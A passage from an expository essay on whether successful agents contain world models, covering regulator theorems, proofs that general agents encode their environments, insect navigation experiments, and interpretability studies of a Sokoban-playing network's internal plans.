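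The popular reading, that every good regulator must contain a model in the ordinary sense, is therefore wrong. Even in the first example, h is only a two-entry table and predicts nothing. The paper's summary also calls the regulator "isomorphic" with the system, which normally implies a one-to-one match, but the proof gives only a function. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some equally good regulators are not models even in their sense, and called these unnecessarily complex. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) called the paper's title and summary possibly "the most misleading" of any math paper Wentworth had seen.

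### From successful regulation to beliefs

A newer theorem covers every successful regulator, but it uses "model" in a different sense. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) ask whether an observer can consistently describe a regulator as having beliefs about its environment. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals.

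The agent has an internal state x, which determines its action, and the environment has a state y. At each step the agent acts, the environment changes, and a sensor reading changes the agent's state. The observer chooses a good set, which consists of the pairs (x, y) that count as success. A regulating set R is then a set of pairs that meets three conditions:

- It contains at least one pair.
- Every pair in it belongs to the good set.
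- Every pair in it leads, one step later, to another pair in it.

If the agent and its environment start at a pair in R, they therefore stay in the good set forever. An agent counts as a good regulator if such a set exists. The observer can then read beliefs from R with the belief map

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

This lists every environment state that R pairs with x, and the observer treats the list as what the agent believes is possible when it is in state x.

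These beliefs have to change in a reasonable way as sensor readings arrive. Virgo and colleagues imagine a person who starts with the same list of states, works out where the agent's action would lead from each one, and crosses out any result that conflicts with the reading. The agent's next belief must include every state the person has left, but it can include more because the agent may forget things.

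Beliefs that come from a regulating set always pass this test. If the agent in state x believes that y is possible, then (x, y) is in R. One step later, the new pair is in R too, because no step leads out of R. The agent in its new state therefore believes that the new environment state is possible, so the person can find no possible state that the agent's belief omits. The argument also works in reverse, so if a set of pairs gives consistent beliefs, no step leads out of it. In this sense, successful regulation and a consistent reading in terms of beliefs are equivalent.

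### What a thermostat can believe

Suppose the acceptable temperatures in a room are 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some scale. The room warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools by one degree while it is off. After each step, a thermostat reads the temperature and switches the heater on at 2 or less and off at 3 or more. One regulating set is

{(on, 1), (on, 2), (off, 3), (off, 4)}

Each of these pairs leads to another pair in the set. From (on, 1), the room warms to 2 and the heater stays on. From (on, 2), the room warms to 3 and the heater switches off. From (off, 3), the room cools to 2 and the heater switches on. From (off, 4), the room cools to 3 and the heater stays off.

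An observer can therefore read "on" as the belief that the temperature is 1 or 2, and "off" as the belief that it is 3 or 4. The beliefs update consistently:

1. The heater is on, so the thermostat believes the temperature is 1 or 2. One step of heating would make it 2 or 3.
2. If the reading is 2, the heater stays on. The new belief is "1 or 2", which includes the right answer.
3. If the reading is 3, the heater switches off. The new belief is "3 or 4", which also includes the right answer.
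4. If the heater was off to begin with, one step of cooling from 3 or 4 would make the temperature 2 or 3. The same two readings lead to the same two beliefs, so the check succeeds again.

The thermostat forgets a lot. After a reading of 2, a person would know the temperature exactly, whereas the thermostat stores only "on".

The thermostat's behavior limits what an observer can consistently attribute to it. If an observer says that "on" means the temperature is exactly 1, the belief it attributes becomes false after one step of heating, when the temperature is 2 and the heater is still on. A thermostat that heated warm rooms and let cold ones cool would have no regulating set, because the temperature would leave the acceptable range from any starting point.

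But the smaller set {(on, 2), (off, 3)} is also a regulating set, and in it "on" means that the temperature is exactly 2. Adding (on, 3) and (off, 2) to the original set gives a third, in which "on" means that the temperature is 1, 2 or 3. All three readings are consistent, and nothing inside the thermostat singles out one as correct. This supports the bolder version of the observer view, at least for machines as simple as a thermostat.

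### The doorstop and the detective

The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has one state, no sensors and one action, staying where it is. If it keeps the door open, a regulating set exists, so an observer can attribute to it the belief that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. This belief never changes, however complicated the surroundings are. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and doubt that it is worth taking seriously. The cellar heater that is always off has a trivial model for the same reason.

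They contrast the doorstop with a detective, who searches for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects until one is left. If someone else had committed the crime, the detective would have found different clues, formed different beliefs and arrested a different person. Virgo and colleagues describe such an agent as highly "intertwined" with its environment. The thermostat lies between these extremes but much closer to the doorstop, as does Herbert if an observer reads the width of its grip as a belief about whether it is holding a can.

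Virgo and colleagues use this contrast to answer the objection that, if everything that succeeds has a model in this sense, saying that a machine succeeds because it has a model explains nothing. They largely accept the point. They write that their models arise from a system's dynamics "rather than being invoked to explain them", and they reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer has to begin by building a model. An observer learns something by attributing a model only to the extent that the model is not trivial.

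Attributing even a simple belief to a thermostat can help an observer predict its mistakes. If someone holds a lit match under the thermostat in a cold room, the heater switches off and the room gets colder. An observer would naturally say that the thermostat wrongly believes the room is warm. A circuit diagram would give the same prediction, so talk of belief is just a convenient shorthand for a thermostat. But nobody can read a detective's brain like a circuit diagram, so attributing beliefs may be the only practical way to predict what a detective will do.

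The word "model" may still not be justified. Thobani objects in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that Conant and Ashby's theorem and a related principle in control theory define an internal model so loosely that they count systems that don't use one. Thobani proposes that a model must make predictions the agent can use. The thermostat would fail this test even under the newer theorem. The prediction that heating will take the room from 2 degrees to 3 appears in the observer's calculations, but the thermostat stores only "on" or "off" and could not use such a prediction to start heating early.

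Thobani's requirement suits the dispute about Brooks better, because Brooks never denied that a robot's internal state could reflect its surroundings. The theorem shows that any successful reactive controller has an implicit world model in a very weak sense. It gives no reason to expect an explicit or predictive model, so it does not count against Brooks's claim that a robot can work without a central one.

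### What nobody has measured

Virgo and colleagues give no measure of how intertwined an agent is with its environment, so the line between a trivial model and a serious one remains informal. One could measure how much the agent's state reveals about the environment, though it would be better to count only information that affects what the agent does. On the simpler measure, the doorstop would score zero, and the thermostat would score one bit once the room had settled into alternating between 2 and 3 degrees, because "on" and "off" would then reveal the temperature. But gluing a thermometer to the doorstop would raise its score without changing how it holds the door.

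The theorem also applies only to systems that change in separate steps and have no randomness, and Virgo and colleagues write that extending it to random systems is not obvious. Their definition treats regulation as all or nothing. If someone could open a window at any moment and let the temperature drop below 1, the thermostat might have no regulating set, even if it kept the room comfortable 99 percent of the time.

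The observer also chooses what to count as the agent, what it is trying to do, and how it does it. Virgo and colleagues suggest that researchers could reduce this freedom to choose by studying every possible choice at once, or by scoring some choices as better than others. The freedom is especially large for a thermostat because it has only one goal. It should shrink for an agent that succeeds at many goals, if researchers can recover a predictive model from the agent's policy alone.

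## The case that general competence requires a learned world model

A thermostat has only one goal, so an observer can describe its beliefs in several equally consistent ways. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite extreme, an agent that can pursue a huge range of goals. They proved that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can work out how its environment behaves, to within a known margin of error. They presented this as an answer to Brooks, whom they credited with the view that all intelligent behavior can emerge without learning explicit representations of the world. That view is stronger than the one Brooks defended in 1991, when he accepted partial models.

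The setup Richens and colleagues used is also more favorable to Brooks than Kirsh's examples were. Kirsh relied largely on facts that a creature cannot sense. Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent always observes the complete current state of its environment, so the only thing it can't observe is what would happen if it acted.

### Environments, goals and failure rates

The environment in the theorem is a controlled Markov process. It has a finite number of states and actions, and the current state and the action taken determine the probability of each next state. For example, suppose a robot can be at its charger, in a hall or in an office, and the door between the hall and the office sticks. If the robot pushes the door from the hall, it reaches the office with probability 0.7 and stays in the hall with probability 0.3. These probabilities don't change over time. The theorem also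 requires at least two actions and that every state can be reached from every other.

The simplest goals specify a state or action and a time, which can be now, the next step or eventually. An agent may have to achieve several of these in order, for example "eventually be in the hall and push, be in the office at the next step, and eventually be at the charger". The goal depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the sequence, so here n is three.

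A composite goal offers a choice of sequences of subgoals. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal's depth, n, is the length of its longest sequence, so if the repair has five subgoals and the report has one, n is 5.

An agent with failure rate d achieves every goal up to depth n with at least (1 − d) times the best possible agent's probability of success. If the best possible robot would achieve a goal half the time, a robot with d = 0.04 has to achieve it at least 48 percent of the time.

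### How accurate the recovered model is

Let P be the true probability of some transition, such as getting through the door after a push, and let P̂ be the estimate that an observer recovers from the agent's policy. Theorem 1 states that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

The table gives this limit for P = 0.5.

| Goal depth n | Largest error if d = 0.04 | Largest error if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
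| 5 | 0.36 | No useful limit |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

At a depth of 5, the theorem guarantees very little even for a nearly perfect agent, since the estimate could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.86. At a depth of 50, the estimate must be between 0.40 and 0.60. An agent with d = 0.9 may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but if it sustains that rate to a depth of 500, an observer can recover as much from it as from the nearly perfect agent at a depth of 50. Richens and colleagues concluded that an agent with any reliable ability to achieve very long sequences of subgoals must have learned an accurate model.

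The guarantee is poor for rare events. If P is 0.01, the limit at n = 50 and d = 0.04 is about 0.02, twice the probability. The theorem therefore allows an agent to be competent at that depth while treating a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible.

### How an agent's choices reveal the odds

The proof gives a procedure for questioning the agent. Suppose the robot with the sticky door is at its charger, and an experimenter gives it a goal it can meet in either of two ways. Both require it to push the door from the hall ten times, returning to the hall after each success. In one, it must get through at most k times, and in the other, more than k times. While still at the charger, the robot must make its first action a push if it is pursuing "at most k" and a wait if it is pursuing "more than k", so that action shows which alternative it has chosen.

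The robot can always get back to the hall eventually, and there is no time limit, so its best possible chance depends only on the door.

1. The experimenter starts with k = 0 and raises it by one each time. At first the robot waits, because it is very likely to get through more often than that.
2. At k = 6, the chance of getting through more than six times is 0.65, and the chance of six or fewer is 0.35. A perfect robot still waits.
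3. At k = 7, the chance of getting through more than seven times is 0.38, and the chance of seven or fewer is 0.62. A perfect robot now pushes.
4. The robot has switched at seven out of ten, so the experimenter estimates P as 0.7.

A robot with d = 0.04 has to switch at the same point, because the worse alternative's chance is always below 96 percent of the better one's. A robot with d = 0.5 could switch at six, seven or eight, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

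The general proof uses the same switch. With m pushes, the chance of getting through at most k times and the chance of getting through at least k times must both be at least (1 − d)/(2 − d) at the switching point, which is close to a half when d is small. A standard inequality then limits how far k can be from the average number of successes, mP, to

√( mP(1 − P) / (1 − d) )

Dividing by m gives the error in the estimate. Each push adds two subgoals and the opening action adds one, so n = 2m + 1. Substituting for m gives the formula in Theorem 1. The experimenter can recover the whole model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

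Each of these goals in effect requires the robot to commit to a prediction about the door before trying it. A defender of Brooks could object that a real robot would push a few times and then decide, using the world as its own model. That often works, and it would work for soda cans, but it fails when the first attempt can be fatal or irreversible. Richens and colleagues suggested that risk of death could have forced animals to solve tasks without practice. The theorem therefore applies to agents that have to be good at new goals immediately, not to agents that can learn each one as they go.

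### Agents that pursue only the next state

Theorem 2 covers what Richens and colleagues call myopic agents, whose goals all concern the state immediately after their next action. Even if such an agent is perfect, its policy does not narrow any transition probability to a range smaller than 0 to 1.

The proof needs only an environment in which all actions have the same effect. Suppose a robot has two buttons, each of which opens a door with probability P, and its goal is to have the door open at the next step. Pressing the left button is optimal whatever the value of P, so someone who watches the robot press it cannot rule out any value.

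The policy can still reveal a ranking. If the buttons might differ and a perfect robot presses the left one, then the left button is at least as likely to work as the right. But a ranking doesn't give probabilities. This fits Brooks's narrower claim, because much of what the lowest layer of his robot Allen did, such as stopping in front of an obstacle, required only a good next action.

### Recovering a model from trained agents

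Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, ten agents for each length. They used a simplified version of the method to recover a model from each agent's choices. The table shows some of the average errors.

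| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More training helped throughout, while goals deeper than 50 added little.

All the agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. This makes d equal to 1, and the formula then gives no limit on the error. The recovered models were still more accurate for agents that could handle deeper goals with an average failure rate of 4 percent, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. An agent that is competent only on average may therefore still reveal a good deal about its environment.

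The errors are less impressive than they look. The paper describes them as averages over every combination of state, action and next state, and at least three-quarters of those combinations have zero probability. If the errors are averaged this way, estimating every probability as zero would give an average error of only 0.05, because the 20 probabilities for each state and action add up to 1. The recovered models have clearly lower errors than this only for the better-trained agents.

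More importantly, the agents already had models. Richens and colleagues built the agents to learn transition probabilities from the training data and use them to plan. The experiment is a fair test of the recovery procedure, because the procedure used only the agents' choices, but it is not evidence that an agent trained without a model would develop one.

### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never acts at random and always observes the exact state. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

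Randomness weakens the guarantee. A robot that flips a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" picks the better alternative half the time, so it always achieves at least half the best possible success rate. Its choices reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore had to require d < 0.5. With m pushes, the limit on the error becomes

√( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1 − d) / (1 − 2d) )

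For P = 0.5, d = 0.04 and 25 pushes (a depth of 51), this is about 0.18, compared with 0.10 for an agent that never acts at random.

The same limit holds if the agent observes only part of its surroundings, or even if every state looks identical to it. A blindfolded robot that moves at random will eventually be in the hall and push the door, and if it continues for long enough, it will do so ten times. Its chance of getting through at most seven times is 0.62, the same as for a robot with perfect vision. The robot needs knowledge only to choose its first action, which commits it to one of the alternatives.

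Cifuentes pointed out that such a robot can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to what the robot observes rather than to the true state, a robot to which everything looks the same could perform perfectly without any information about the door. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the result false. The extension therefore shows that the test goals have little to do with getting around. They measure whether the agent's choices match the probabilities, and a robot could pass while being useless at fetching anything by a deadline.

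Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. In the ten-push example, any of 968 different orders of success and failure satisfies "at most seven". Cifuentes used goals with only two sequences each, such as getting through the door several times in a row or failing once. When P is 0.7, a perfect robot chooses three successes in a row (probability 0.343) over one failure (0.3), but chooses one failure over four successes in a row (0.24). These two choices show that P is between 0.68 and 0.72. For agents that do not act at random, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in Theorem 1. Richens and colleagues had used goals of this type in their experiment.

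### One task and many tasks

None of this applies to the can-collecting robot Herbert, because it pursued one goal and nobody could give it another. An experimenter could not have offered it a choice between two offices and inferred anything from where it went. Theorem 2 doesn't cover Herbert either, since fetching a can takes many steps. Neither theorem covers even the map-building robot Toto. It accepted different destinations, but the goal "eventually reach this landmark" has a depth of one, and Theorem 1 requires a depth of at least two.

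Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measured what can be learned from a narrow agent. They objected that the goals in Theorem 1 form a class that "feels unnatural", and considered an agent that maximizes a single reward, which depends on the states it visits. If every possible environment is equally likely beforehand, and the agent is perfect, has no memory and never acts at random, then its policy carries exactly

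(number of states) × log₂(number of actions)

bits of information about the environment.

The proof uses the fact that almost every environment has exactly one best policy. Swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so every policy is best in an equal share of environments. With 20 states and five actions there are 5²⁰ policies, so learning which one is best reduces the number of possible environments by a factor of 5²⁰, or about 46 bits of information.

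A complete model of such an environment has 1,900 independent probabilities. Just recording whether each one is high or low would take up to 1,900 bits, so 46 bits is a tiny part of a model. Herbert's rule of turning left on leaving an office is a small-scale example. One could infer from it that home lay to the east, which is one bit if east and west were equally likely beforehand, but not how often doors were shut or which desks had cans.

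Most useful agents lie between Herbert and an agent that can achieve every composite goal. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, 2026) proves a version of Theorem 1 for these agents. The agent has to perform well on most tasks rather than all, and an observer can recover a model of only the actions that reliably work for the agent in a given state. For a robot arm, that would include picking up a block within reach but not one across the room. This model is much closer than the original theorem's to the partial models that Brooks accepted.

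Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a more direct criticism in *World Models in Pieces*. They proved that if an imperfect agent has no memory and chooses actions from the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate d below 1, it does worse than d on some deep enough goal. Errors can compound, as they did in Shakey's long plans. An agent with 99 percent of the best possible chance of success at each repetition of a step has only 37 percent of the best possible chance of completing 100 repetitions.

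This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which fixes a maximum depth. But Richens and colleagues also wrote that for any d below 1, an observer can recover an arbitrarily accurate model if n is large enough. Although this is mathematically true, Lu and colleagues' result shows that a class of imperfect agents could never meet the condition.

Lu and colleagues proposed testing one transition at a time instead. In a simulated maze with 625 cells, they gave an agent an incomplete model and used goals like those in Theorem 1 to find the transitions it had learned accurately. The agent consistently fetched a key and unlocked a door when they placed these at transitions that passed the test, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that failed. The test requires the true probabilities or good estimates of them, so researchers can use it to check an agent in a familiar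 environment but not to learn how an unfamiliar one works.

They also proved that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, an observer can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behavior counts as competent. This supports the observer view for incompetent agents, whose apparent model may be the observer's invention. For competent agents, Theorem 1 counts strongly against that view, because the recovered probabilities must be close to the true ones. Theorem 1 also avoids the main weakness of Conant and Ashby's theorem, which is that an unchanging response could satisfy it.

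### Whether a recoverable model is a model the agent has

Richens and colleagues wrote that they had proved only that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. They made no claim about what the agent knows.

The sticky door shows why the difference matters. Suppose a designer stores the best first action for each k from 0 to 10 in a table with 11 entries. The entry is "wait" for k up to 6 and "push" from k = 7. A robot that looks up its first action in this table passes the test, and an experimenter can recover the estimate of 0.7. But 0.7 isn't stored anywhere in the robot, and nothing in the robot predicts what the door will do, so the table fails Thobani's requirement that a model make predictions the agent can use.

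Brooks had already said that information only implicit in a robot's wiring does not count as a representation. By his standard, the table does not represent the door, and Theorem 1 does not refute his claim about explicit representations. The disagreement is therefore partly about words. Richens and colleagues showed that a general agent must have an implicit world model containing enough information to make predictions, while Brooks denied that a robot must have an explicit one.

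I would not dismiss the theorem on these grounds, however, because a table cannot make an agent general. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, there are 100 state-action pairs, and a subgoal can accept any set of these pairs at any of three times. That allows about 4 × 10³⁰ subgoals, not counting sequences of them. Ginsberg's objection to stored reactions therefore applies fully, and a smaller controller would have to exploit regularities, as Chapman's Blockhead did. Here, the regularity behind all the right choices is how the environment behaves, which 2,000 transition probabilities describe completely. A compact agent that handles so many goals probably computes its actions from something like those probabilities. This argument from economy is not part of the proof, but it makes a usable model much more likely.

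The word "learned" also goes beyond the proof, which concerns only the finished policy. A designer could have built the information into the policy, as Connell did with Herbert, or natural selection could have. The conference version of the paper was titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but "contain" describes the result better than "need".

Richens and colleagues also argued that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, meaning that training an agent without a separate predictive component cannot avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works. That follows if the agent has to be as general as the theorem requires. They added that this favors building agents with explicit models, which is much less certain. Training without a separate model might produce the necessary information anyway, and Zhu notes that a single system can learn both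 to predict and to act. No theorem about the choices of networks trained this way can settle whether they contain models that they use, because that depends on their internal activity.

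## What has been found inside insects and trained networks

To find out whether insects and trained networks contain models that they use, researchers have both examined and altered their internal activity. Altering it gives stronger evidence, because a system can carry information that it never uses. If a researcher changes a piece of stored information and the behavior changes to match, the system was using that information.

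Insects are the natural place to start, since Brooks built his robots with insect-level intelligence in mind.

### The digger wasp

A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* brings a paralyzed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect the burrow, and then comes out and drags the cricket in. In 1879, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described moving the cricket a short way while a wasp was inside. The wasp put the cricket back at the entrance and inspected the burrow again. Fabre moved the cricket about 40 times, and the wasp repeated its inspection every time. Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later made the story famous as an example of behavior that looks thoughtful but is purely mechanical.

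In *The Sphex Story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the anecdote back to the original experiments and found that the results varied much more than in the anecdote. Some of Fabre's wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three displacements. Later experimenters also got mixed results, and endless repetition was never the usual result.

The wasps that stopped inspecting must have changed internally, because the scene at the entrance was the same each time. The change could be as simple as a response that weakens with use, so the experiments are evidence only of stored state. The wasp that repeated the inspection 40 times is poor evidence against stored state. Brooks's robot Allen could also have returned repeatedly to the same unreachable goal, but a wasp might have a good reason to check any burrow it has left unguarded.

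### Crickets and Webb's robots

A female cricket has to recognize the song of her own species, locate its source, and walk there. In the 1990s, Barbara Webb built wheeled robots to test whether simple wiring could do this. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes the mechanism in the cricket.

The cricket has an eardrum on each front leg, and a tube joins them. Sound from the left reaches the left eardrum directly and also through the tube. The two signals arrive out of step, which makes that eardrum respond more strongly. Each eardrum drives a neuron that turns the cricket toward that side, and activity in these neurons fades at a rate that suits the rhythm of the species' song.

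An example with made-up numbers shows how this selects the right song. Suppose a male is singing on the left, and each pulse of his song adds 1 to the activity of the left neuron and 0.8 to that of the right. Half the activity fades between pulses, and the cricket turns when either neuron reaches 1.5.

1. The first pulse raises the left neuron to 1, and this fades to 0.5.
2. The second pulse raises it to 1.5, so the cricket turns left. The right neuron would have needed four pulses.
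3. If another species sings half as fast, three-quarters of the activity fades between pulses. The left neuron then never gets above about 1.33, and the cricket doesn't turn.

The cricket ignores the slow song without comparing it to a stored description of the right one. Webb's robots worked similarly. They steered to a loudspeaker that played a male's song and failed to follow songs with the wrong rhythm. When two loudspeakers played the right song, a robot went to one of them, although its program had no step for choosing between them. A later version used only four simulated neurons.

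Real crickets also use few neurons to process song. According to *Critical Song Features for Auditory Pattern Recognition in Crickets*, their hearing receptors converge on two neurons that lead up to a small number of neurons in the brain. But unlike the first robots, crickets probably recognize song with a circuit separate from steering, which then lets them steer toward almost any sound for a while. *Sequential Filtering Processes Shape Feature Detection in Crickets* reports that females also steer toward unattractive sounds that experimenters mix into a male's song. Those sounds should not attract them if recognition were only a by-product of steering. *An auditory-responsive interneuron descending from the cricket brain* places the recognition circuit in the brain and notes that nobody had yet identified the neurons that carry its output back to the thorax.

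The robots found a "mate" without a map or any prediction, which supports Brooks's claim about very simple intelligence. The real cricket seems to use a little stored state as well, to record that it has recently heard the right song.

### Desert ants on stilts

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* store more information. They search for food on winding trips of up to 1,200 meters across salt pans with few or no landmarks, then walk straight back to the nest. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* explains that they do this with a "home vector", a running record of the direction and distance to the nest. An ant combines the distance it has walked with its direction, which it gets mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarized light in the sky. If it goes 30 meters north and then 40 meters east, its home vector should point 30 meters south and 40 meters west, a straight walk of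 50 meters.

In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues tested how ants measure distance. They trained ants to walk ten meters along a channel from the nest to food. At the food, they lengthened some ants' legs with stilts made of pig bristles and shortened the legs of others, then put all the ants in a second channel to walk home. Ants with normal legs walked about ten meters before they began to search for the nest. The ants on stilts walked about 15 meters, and those with shortened legs walked about six. When the ants with altered legs later made the whole trip, both groups judged the distance well.

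This is what would happen if an ant stored something like a number of steps on the way out and took the same number back. *Walking on inclines* says the experiment proved that ants have some kind of step counter. The ants could not have been sensing the nest, since they stopped where there was none.

Besides the counter, ants have a second distance gauge, based on how the ground appears to move beneath their eyes. *Two distance memories in desert ants* describes separate memories for the two gauges. Ants also judge the way home accurately after a walk lengthened by a series of hills. They appear to correct for slope without storing height, according to *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector*.

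The home vector is stored state that represents the location of a place far out of sight, and Kirsh said a creature cannot get this kind of fact by sensing alone. But the vector consists of about two numbers, and Allen's Integrate module kept a similar total. The ant is therefore a problem only for the view that insects store nothing, which Brooks did not hold. Like any stored description, the vector can also become false. When Wittlinger's group changed the ants' legs, the ants continued to rely on a vector that was now wrong.

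### Whether dragonflies predict

Dragonflies catch between 83 and 97 percent of the prey they pursue. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* reports that they fly toward where the prey is going to be, rather than where it is. A simple feedback rule can produce this behavior, even though it looks like prediction.

Suppose a dragonfly flies at five meters per second, and its prey is three meters to the north, flying east at three meters per second. If the dragonfly heads north, the prey drifts to its right. The rule is to turn toward the drift until it stops. It stops when the dragonfly's eastward speed matches the prey's, which leaves four meters per second for moving north. The dragonfly then meets the prey after 0.75 seconds, 2.25 meters east of where the prey started, without having calculated the meeting point.

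Some insects probably use a rule of this kind. *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller* states its finding in its title. *Avoiding obstacles while intercepting a moving target* found that similar feedback could explain how one of these flies avoids obstacles during a chase. The fly doesn't need to know its distance from anything for either task.

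The better evidence for prediction in dragonflies comes from their head movements, which Matteo Mischiati and colleagues (2015) recorded along with their body movements during attacks. When a dragonfly turned its body, it turned its head the other way at almost the same moment and kept the prey in the center of its view. The head turned too quickly to be responding to a visible shift in the prey, so the dragonfly must predict how its own turn will move the image. The timing suggested that it also predicts the steady part of the prey's motion. When the prey swerved unexpectedly, the dragonfly reacted only after the normal visual delay. *Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior*, a study of human pursuit, cites this work as evidence that pursuers rely on models of their targets.

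How dragonflies choose their flight path is less clear. Chance (2019), in *Strategies of dragonfly interception*, notes that they hold the prey at a constant bearing only briefly, just before capture. So there is good evidence that dragonflies predict over a fraction of a second, which is a very narrow world model. None of these studies suggests that a dragonfly compares possible attacks before it takes off.

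This is still awkward for a strong version of Brooks's position, because dragonflies are insects acting quickly in a changing world, which is what he thought insects did best. But it doesn't conflict with his objection to central models, because the prediction serves only one activity.

### A network that learned to plan in Sokoban

Trained networks are easier to study, because researchers can record and change any part of their activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible. The game therefore doesn't meet Kirsh's condition that actions that look good now should not do irreversible harm later.

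The network uses DRC, a general design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has no separate model of the game and no search program. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and the network runs through all three layers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained it by trial and error for 250 million steps, with rewards for getting boxes onto targets and a small penalty for every step. It then solved 97.3 percent of levels it had not been trained on.

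Success alone can't show that the network plans, because a large enough set of stored reactions could also succeed. Bush and colleagues therefore required evidence that the network forms plans, that it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans affect what it does.

#### Reading the plan

They began with probes, which are simple programs meant to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would be pushed off that square again and, if so, in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would step onto the square again and, if so, from which side. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never.

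The simplest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for the square being probed. Bush and colleagues scored them with an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect probe and falls with missed cases and false alarms. They gave the five answers equal weight in the average, because "never" was correct so often that a probe could otherwise score well by always giving that answer. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the original picture of the square.

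The baseline scored about 0.25 for boxes and 0.23 for the player, while probes on the network's second layer scored about 0.93 and 0.86. This baseline is rather easy to beat because it received only the contents of one square. When Bush and colleagues also gave the probes the eight neighboring squares, the baseline for boxes rose to about 0.52, but probes on the second layer still reached 0.95.

When drawn as arrows on the grid, the probes' outputs usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The network's plan is quite different from the ones STRIPS made for Shakey, which were ordered lists of actions. Bush and colleagues tried to read such a list from the network by using probes to predict its move one step ahead, two steps ahead, and so on up to ten. These probes did only a little better than their baseline, although they had 64 times as many parameters. The network apparently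 records where each box should go and computes the next move from that.

#### Revising it

The arrows also changed before the network acted. In one specially made level, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. That route was short, but the box would have blocked the corridor and cut the player off from another box. Over the next few rounds of computation, the arrows through the corridor disappeared and a longer route took their place. In another level, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target. One box could not reach any other target, and the network rerouted the other box.

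These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans. They are weaker evidence than the probe scores because Bush and colleagues chose them for illustration and did not report how often the network improved a bad plan in this way.

#### Changing it

The strongest evidence came from writing a new plan into the network. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, which the network normally solved by the short route. In 200 levels the routes were for the player, and in another 200 they were for a box. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they did the same with random patterns of similar strength.

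| Layer changed | Player takes long route | Random control | Box takes long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns sometimes worked quite well, perhaps because disrupting the short route is enough to make the network more likely to take the long one, but their results varied widely. The learned patterns did better in every case. The probes had therefore found information that the network uses to choose its actions, and the network filled in most of the long route itself.

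#### Extra time

Bush and colleagues also made the network stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The plans that the probes decoded became more accurate during the wait, and the network then solved more of the difficult levels. A stored table of reactions would gain nothing from a pause, since looking up the same situation again gives the same answer. The benefit from pausing appeared at about the same stage of training as the readable plans.

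*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4.7 percent improvement for a network of this design that received the first picture of each level ten times. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), earlier work by some of the same researchers, the network often paused on its own for a few steps before acting, and its plan changed faster during those steps.

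#### How the plan forms

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a separately trained network of the same design, on 10×10 grids, and worked out much of the procedure from its connections. They found that 59 of its 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square, store routes. For example, high activity in a "right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will go right. A route develops roughly as follows:

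1. The network marks a few possible moves next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Activity in a "right" channel spreads to the next square on the right, where the box would be after the push. Similar connections extend routes backward from the targets, and others allow turns.
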